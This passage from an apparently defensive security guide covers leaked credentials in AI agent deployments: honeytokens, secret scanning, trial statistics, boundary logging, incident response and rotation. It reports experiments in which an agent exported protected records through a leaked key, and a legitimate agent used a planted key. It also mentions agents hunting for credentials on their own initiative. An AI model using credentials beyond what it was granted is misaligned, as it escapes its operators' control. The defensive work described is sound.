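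Ghifiardi (2026), in *Optional Traps*, measured what planted credentials add. He set an attacking agent, run by a small 4-billion-parameter model, against a mock API whose debugging page leaked a real key. The agent exported the protected records in all 20 sessions. With the debugging page removed, it succeeded in none of 20. With a planted key on that page instead of the real one, it again succeeded in none, and the server detected the key's use and cut the agent off in 19 of the 20 sessions. Closing the leak was enough to prevent the exports, and the planted key let the defender identify the attacker.

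The placement of decoys also matters. In an earlier trial, a somewhat larger model ignored decoys beside a real leak and went straight to the real key, though Ghifiardi ran only one session in each set-up. A planted token therefore cannot replace the inventory.

An alarm doesn't prove an attack. In another of Ghifiardi's runs, a legitimate agent that had the correct key in its instructions used the planted one instead and lost its access. He recommends responses that are easy to reverse, such as the 15-minute block he used. The example company could pause the session until someone has read its transcript. A pause also suits an agent that looked for credentials on its own initiative, which would trigger the same alarm as a hijacked one.

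A honeytoken can also reveal a leak before anyone uses the token. *Caught in the Act(ivation)* (2026) describes a prototype that puts honeytokens in the text a model sees, keeps the real credentials with the program that runs its tools, and searches the model's output for the honeytokens. The prototype does not cover credentials in the structured arguments of tool calls, so a company that copies it should check those arguments as well.

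### Scanning transcripts, logs, images and artefacts

For the fourth check, the company should scan for leaked secrets in session transcripts, server logs, container images, and files or code that agents produce.

General-purpose scanners look for strings in the format of a known key, which works much better for some keys than for others. *Keys on Doormats* (Demir, Vekaria and colleagues, 2026) scanned about 10 million websites and found roughly 2 million candidate keys for 14 services, but only 1,748 of them worked. Most of the false matches came from a broad pattern for GitHub tokens, which also matches ordinary tracking numbers. Telegram's keys have a distinctive format, and 85 percent of the matches for them were real.

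The example company should therefore start each of its tokens with a fixed prefix, such as `exco_app_`. A scanner can then find every string with that prefix, hash it and look up the hash in the token database. The matching record shows whether the token is still valid, whose it is and whether it is one of the planted ones. A commercial scanner has no way to check a private company's tokens.

Scans for secrets need to cover build output, including container images, as well as source code. Demir and colleagues found that 62 percent of the exposures in JavaScript files were in bundles produced by build tools. The Hacker News' *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) reports that the security company GitGuardian found secrets in 18 percent of the Docker images it scanned, and that 15 percent of those secrets were valid. Many of these images came from registries that their owners had left open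 by accident, so the rates may be lower at careful companies.

Code from agents deserves particular attention when checking for leaked secrets. GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) reports that public commits co-authored by Claude Code contained secrets about twice as often as public commits in general. GitGuardian sells secret scanning, so it has a commercial interest in this finding, and the comparison does not show whether the agent or the developer added the secret. In either case, scanning the bug fixer's changes before the proxy pushes them takes little effort.

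### What repeated trials can establish

The company may also want to measure how often its agents try to use a credential they find. It could plant a token within their reach, give them realistic tasks, some containing hostile text, and count the sessions in which an agent tries to use the token.

Suppose that 100 trials produce no use. If the true rate is *p* and the trials are independent, the chance of that result is (1 − *p*)<sup>100</sup>. The 95 percent upper bound is the rate at which this chance falls to 5 percent:

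*p* = 1 − 0.05<sup>1/100</sup> ≈ 0.030

So the trials are compatible with any rate up to about 3 percent. For *n* trials with no use, the bound is roughly 3 ÷ *n*:

| Trials with no use | Upper bound on the rate | Sessions a month at that rate, out of 6,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% | 835 |
| 100 | 3.0% | 177 |
| 300 | 1.0% | 60 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 6 |

Ghifiardi gives a bound of 16.1 percent for his own 20 sessions because he uses a two-sided interval. By either method, 20 clean trials provide very little evidence.

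The bound applies only to the conditions of the trials. If all 100 trials contain the same hostile text, they measure only the agent's response to that text, and a determined attacker will try others. Even if each attempt has a 3 percent chance of success, someone who makes 50 independent attempts has a 78 percent chance of succeeding at least once. A new model, a new tool or a change to the agent's instructions also requires new trials.

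An agent may also fail to use a credential because it is incompetent. In one of Ghifiardi's runs, all 90 attempts to export records went to an address that did not exist, so the lack of exports was little evidence that the defence worked. A useful trial includes a comparison in which the credential works and the agent has a reason to use it.

Trials like these can reveal a problem, but passing them is weak evidence that there isn't one. The permission test gives far stronger evidence because its result does not depend on the model.

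### What to log at each boundary

GitHub logs at each boundary between components in its Agentic Workflows, so that investigators can reconstruct what an agent did. The example company can do the same:

| Boundary | GitHub's record | The company's record |
|---|---|---|
| Outgoing traffic | The firewall logs network activity and destinations | The proxy logs the session, method, host, path, matching rule and the name of the credential it added |
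| Model calls | The model-API proxy logs details of requests and replies | The model gateway logs the session, model, usage, cost and any refusal |
| Tool calls | The tool gateway and tool servers log each call | The tools listener logs the session, the tool and the time |
| Agent's container | GitHub's added monitoring logs reads of environment variables | The same, if practical |
| Control API | The enterprise audit log lists each action and how the caller authenticated | The control API logs the token's identifier, operation, target, decision and source address, and any session or token the request created |

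The company should send these records to a separate machine that agents cannot reach. Records made inside the container are the least trustworthy, because code running there may be able to interfere with them. The company should keep authorisation headers and, by default, request contents out of all records. It should also remove query strings from logged URLs, since some programs put keys there.

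The control API's log must identify a token without containing it. GitHub's *About token data in the audit log for an enterprise* describes entries that hold the token's SHA-256 hash, its type and its scopes. If someone finds a leaked GitHub token, they can hash it and search the log for every action taken with it.

The example company already stores hashes and could log those, but a short random identifier for each token is easier to read:

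```json
{
  "time": "2026-10-07T10:02:11Z",
  "request_id": "r-88213",
  "token_id": "tok-5f2c",
  "operation": "create_session",
  "decision": "allowed",
  "created": "session-1042",
  "source": "10.0.4.7"
}
```

The server deletes a session's tokens when the session ends. To let an investigator trace an old token to its session, the company needs a permanent log entry that links each identifier to the token's hash and owner. The server should also log the hash of any unrecognised token it receives, because the token may be one it has already deleted.

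### How long leaked keys keep working

Demir and colleagues found that the keys in their study had been public for 12 months on average. This probably overstates the life of a typical leaked key, because a scan on a given day is more likely to catch a key that stays up for years than one revoked within hours.

Within two weeks after the researchers emailed the owners a warning, the number of keys still exposed on websites fell by half, from 1,405 to 706. The number that still worked fell by only 26 percent, from 1,175 to 865, and 660 of them still worked after 172 days. Some owners probably never read the email. But many of those who responded deleted the key from the page and left it valid, so anyone who had already copied it could still use it.

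GitGuardian found that nearly 70 percent of the keys it had confirmed as valid in 2022 were still valid in January 2025, and just over 64 percent were still valid in January 2026. The company suggests that fear of an outage keeps teams from replacing keys.

### Responding to a leak

Responding to a leak depends on someone noticing it first. Anthropic tells customers that it can detect unusual use of an environment key but cannot know that the key was compromised. The example company might learn of a leak from an alarm on a planted token, a scan result, or sessions that nobody remembers starting.

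GitHub's *Respond to a security incident* advises treating a signal as real if a quick check can't rule it out, and containing the threat before investigating it fully. Suppose that the bug fixer's token leaked at 10:00 and the company finds out at 14:00. The response then goes in this order:

1. **Stop the sessions.** Revoking a token doesn't stop agents that it has already started, so the company stops every session the token created, along with their sub-agents. The thief could also have sent instructions to the bug fixer's legitimate sessions, so those stop too. The launch code tells Docker to delete each container when it exits, so the operator should pause the container and copy its files first.
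2. **Revoke the token.** The company's server can do this in the same database transaction as it marks the sessions as stopped, which leaves no moment for the thief to start another. With a hosted service these are separate requests, and the operator should look again afterwards for sessions created in between.
3. **Replace it.** The bug fixer gets a new token, which must not go back to the place that leaked. Someone then checks that the bug fixer works with it.
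4. **Review what the token did.** An investigator searches the logs for its identifier, then for the identifiers of the sessions it created, and follows those through the proxy and the model gateway.
5. **Remove the cause.** If the token escaped through a log, the company fixes the logging and deletes the copies, after saving what the investigation needs.

The review in step 4 is harder because the thief and the bug fixer used the same token, so they have the same identifier in the log. The source address may distinguish them, but the bug fixer's own list of the sessions it requested is better evidence, since any session missing from it probably came from the thief. At the limit of 20 new sessions an hour, the token could have started 80 sessions in those four hours, at a cost of up to $400. The bug fixer would normally have started about 20 in that time.

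A leaked administrator's token requires a wider review because its holder could have issued other tokens or raised spending limits, and revoking the token does not undo those changes. GitHub similarly tells its customers to look for new deploy keys, webhooks and runners that an attacker might use to get back in.

For a token that can start agents, revoking before assessing the leak is clearly better, because a thief can do serious damage during the assessment. Revoking first also causes little disruption. If installing the replacement takes 15 minutes, the bug fixer starts one or two sessions late. GitGuardian's *The Art of Protecting Secrets* also advises revoking first, but its *What to do if you expose a secret* suggests assessing the secret and checking for unauthorised use, then rotating it with the least disruption.

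The example company needs someone who can revoke a token at any hour. But in its table, only the administrator can do this, and the administrator's token is deliberately hard to reach. GitHub's API lets anyone who knows the value of certain types of token revoke them. The company could allow the same, because a thief gains nothing by revoking a stolen token.

### Rotation with two keys, and when overlap is wrong

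*Handling secrets*, a standard from the UK's tax authority, HMRC, requires teams to be able to rotate secrets (replace them with new ones) both periodically and after a suspected disclosure, and recommends automating rotation. It also advises using separate secrets for each service, which shortens recovery.

During routine rotation, the old and new tokens can overlap so that nothing stops working. The company issues a second token for the bug fixer while the first remains valid. It installs the new token on each of the bug fixer's servers, then watches the control API's log for the old token's identifier. Once the old token has gone unused for long enough, the company revokes it. The wait depends on how often the application's least frequent job runs, since an overlap of one week would break a monthly report that still used the old token. Setting an expiry date on the old token at the start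 ensures that it stops working even if someone forgets to revoke it.

After a leak, it is wrong to keep the old token valid alongside its replacement, because the thief can continue to use it. The harm is greater if the old credential can be used to obtain the new one. Attackers may have kept their access to the security scanner Trivy this way, and LiteLLM's maintainers believe the attack on their own project began through Trivy.

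Attackers stole a privileged token from Trivy's automated build system in late February 2026. The maintainers disclosed the incident on 1 March and rotated their credentials, but some old credentials remained valid, according to *Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026) by Aqua Security, the company behind Trivy. The GitHub advisory *Trivy ecosystem supply chain was briefly compromised* (2026) adds that the rotation took a few days, during which the attackers could have used a valid token to steal the new secrets. On 19 March, the attackers published a malicious version of Trivy. They returned on 22 March, after a further attempt to contain them. The malicious LiteLLM packages appeared two days later.

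If malware reached the example company's orchestration server, the company should revoke every credential the server could read before creating any replacements. It should then issue the new credentials from a clean machine and install them on a rebuilt server. All its agents would stop in the meantime, which is acceptable because only about six run at once.
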